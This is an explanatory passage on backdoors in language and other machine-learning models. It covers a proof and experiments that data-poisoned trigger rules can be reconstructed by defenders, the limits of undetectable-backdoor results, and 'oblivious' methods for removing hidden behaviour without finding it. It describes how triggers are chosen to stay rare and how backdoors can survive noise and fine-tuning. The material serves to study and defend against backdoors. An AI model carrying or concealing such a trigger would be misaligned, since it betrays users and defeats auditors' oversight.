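*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports this with a proof about backdoors planted through training data. Suppose an attacker's secret rule decides which inputs are triggers, and the model learns the rule only from labelled examples. The training process is then an efficient way to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the process and learn it too, so the attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples.

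Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easier rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the harder rule, one had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add up the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained each model with 10,000 triggers, and the defender trained another copy on an equal number of labelled examples. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

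| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new examples | Defender's model, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models memorised many training examples but didn't learn the rule, so the backdoor failed on new triggers. With the easier rule, the backdoor worked, but the defender could reconstruct it almost as accurately. Kaneko found the same trade-off for three published backdoors that use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words as triggers.

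The defender still has to get examples of triggers, which is often the hardest part of an audit. In another experiment, a trigger had to contain several secret strings, and Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples as with correctly labelled data. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The proof also covers only reconstructing a rule from examples, not noticing that a model has a backdoor.

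Extending this argument to goals that models acquire from ordinary data or rewards seems reasonable. Kaneko shows that it covers the poisoning of human preference data, which is commonly used to train chatbots. But a goal that emerges by accident isn't a fixed rule with labelled triggers, so the result applies to such goals only by analogy. The analogy suggests that the main difficulty would be finding the circumstances in which the model acts on the goal, which can be hard.

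The undetectability proofs also concern triggers that almost never occur by accident in normal inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that triggers must be this rare because an undetectable backdoor has to leave the classifier's ordinary accuracy intact. A goal that influences a chatbot's everyday recommendations doesn't meet this condition. A malicious developer who wants a language model to respond to one secret password is a more serious concern. Choudhary and colleagues cite a theoretical method for planting undetectable backdoors in language models, but it depends on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

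### Removing a behaviour without finding it

Even if auditors can't detect a backdoor, they may be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives a wrong answer for 15 per cent of inputs. Suppose the program works with remainders after division by some large number. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. If u is 17, for example, 40 + 25 becomes 57 + 8. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, even if the program always gets 40 + 25 wrong. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. After 101 repetitions,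 the final answer is wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

An attacker can choose which inputs the program gets wrong, but can't control which random inputs the user asks about. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work for models whose correct answers closely follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. The methods need only the model's answers, not its weights, and don't rely on any assumption about how someone might have tampered with it.

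These techniques assume that the correct answer to one question can be worked out from the answers to random others. That is true of addition, but nobody knows of a similar relation for working out good advice about printers from a chatbot's answers to random questions. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

Simpler remedies are less dependable. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered adding random noise to each input. This can disrupt a trigger if the defender knows how large a change the trigger requires, but an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it. They also proved that some backdoors survive further training. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their own backdoors in some models, but not reliably. A client could instead supply the random numbers for training and demand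 proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. This would prevent backdoors that depend on tampering with those numbers, but it is expensive and doesn't help a client who also relies on the company to choose the procedure.

Self-correction would also preserve a bias that affects all of a model's answers, because its answers to the random questions would be biased too. Pooling many answers could reveal such a bias, so removing behaviour without detecting it is most useful when the behaviour is too rare for pooling to reveal.
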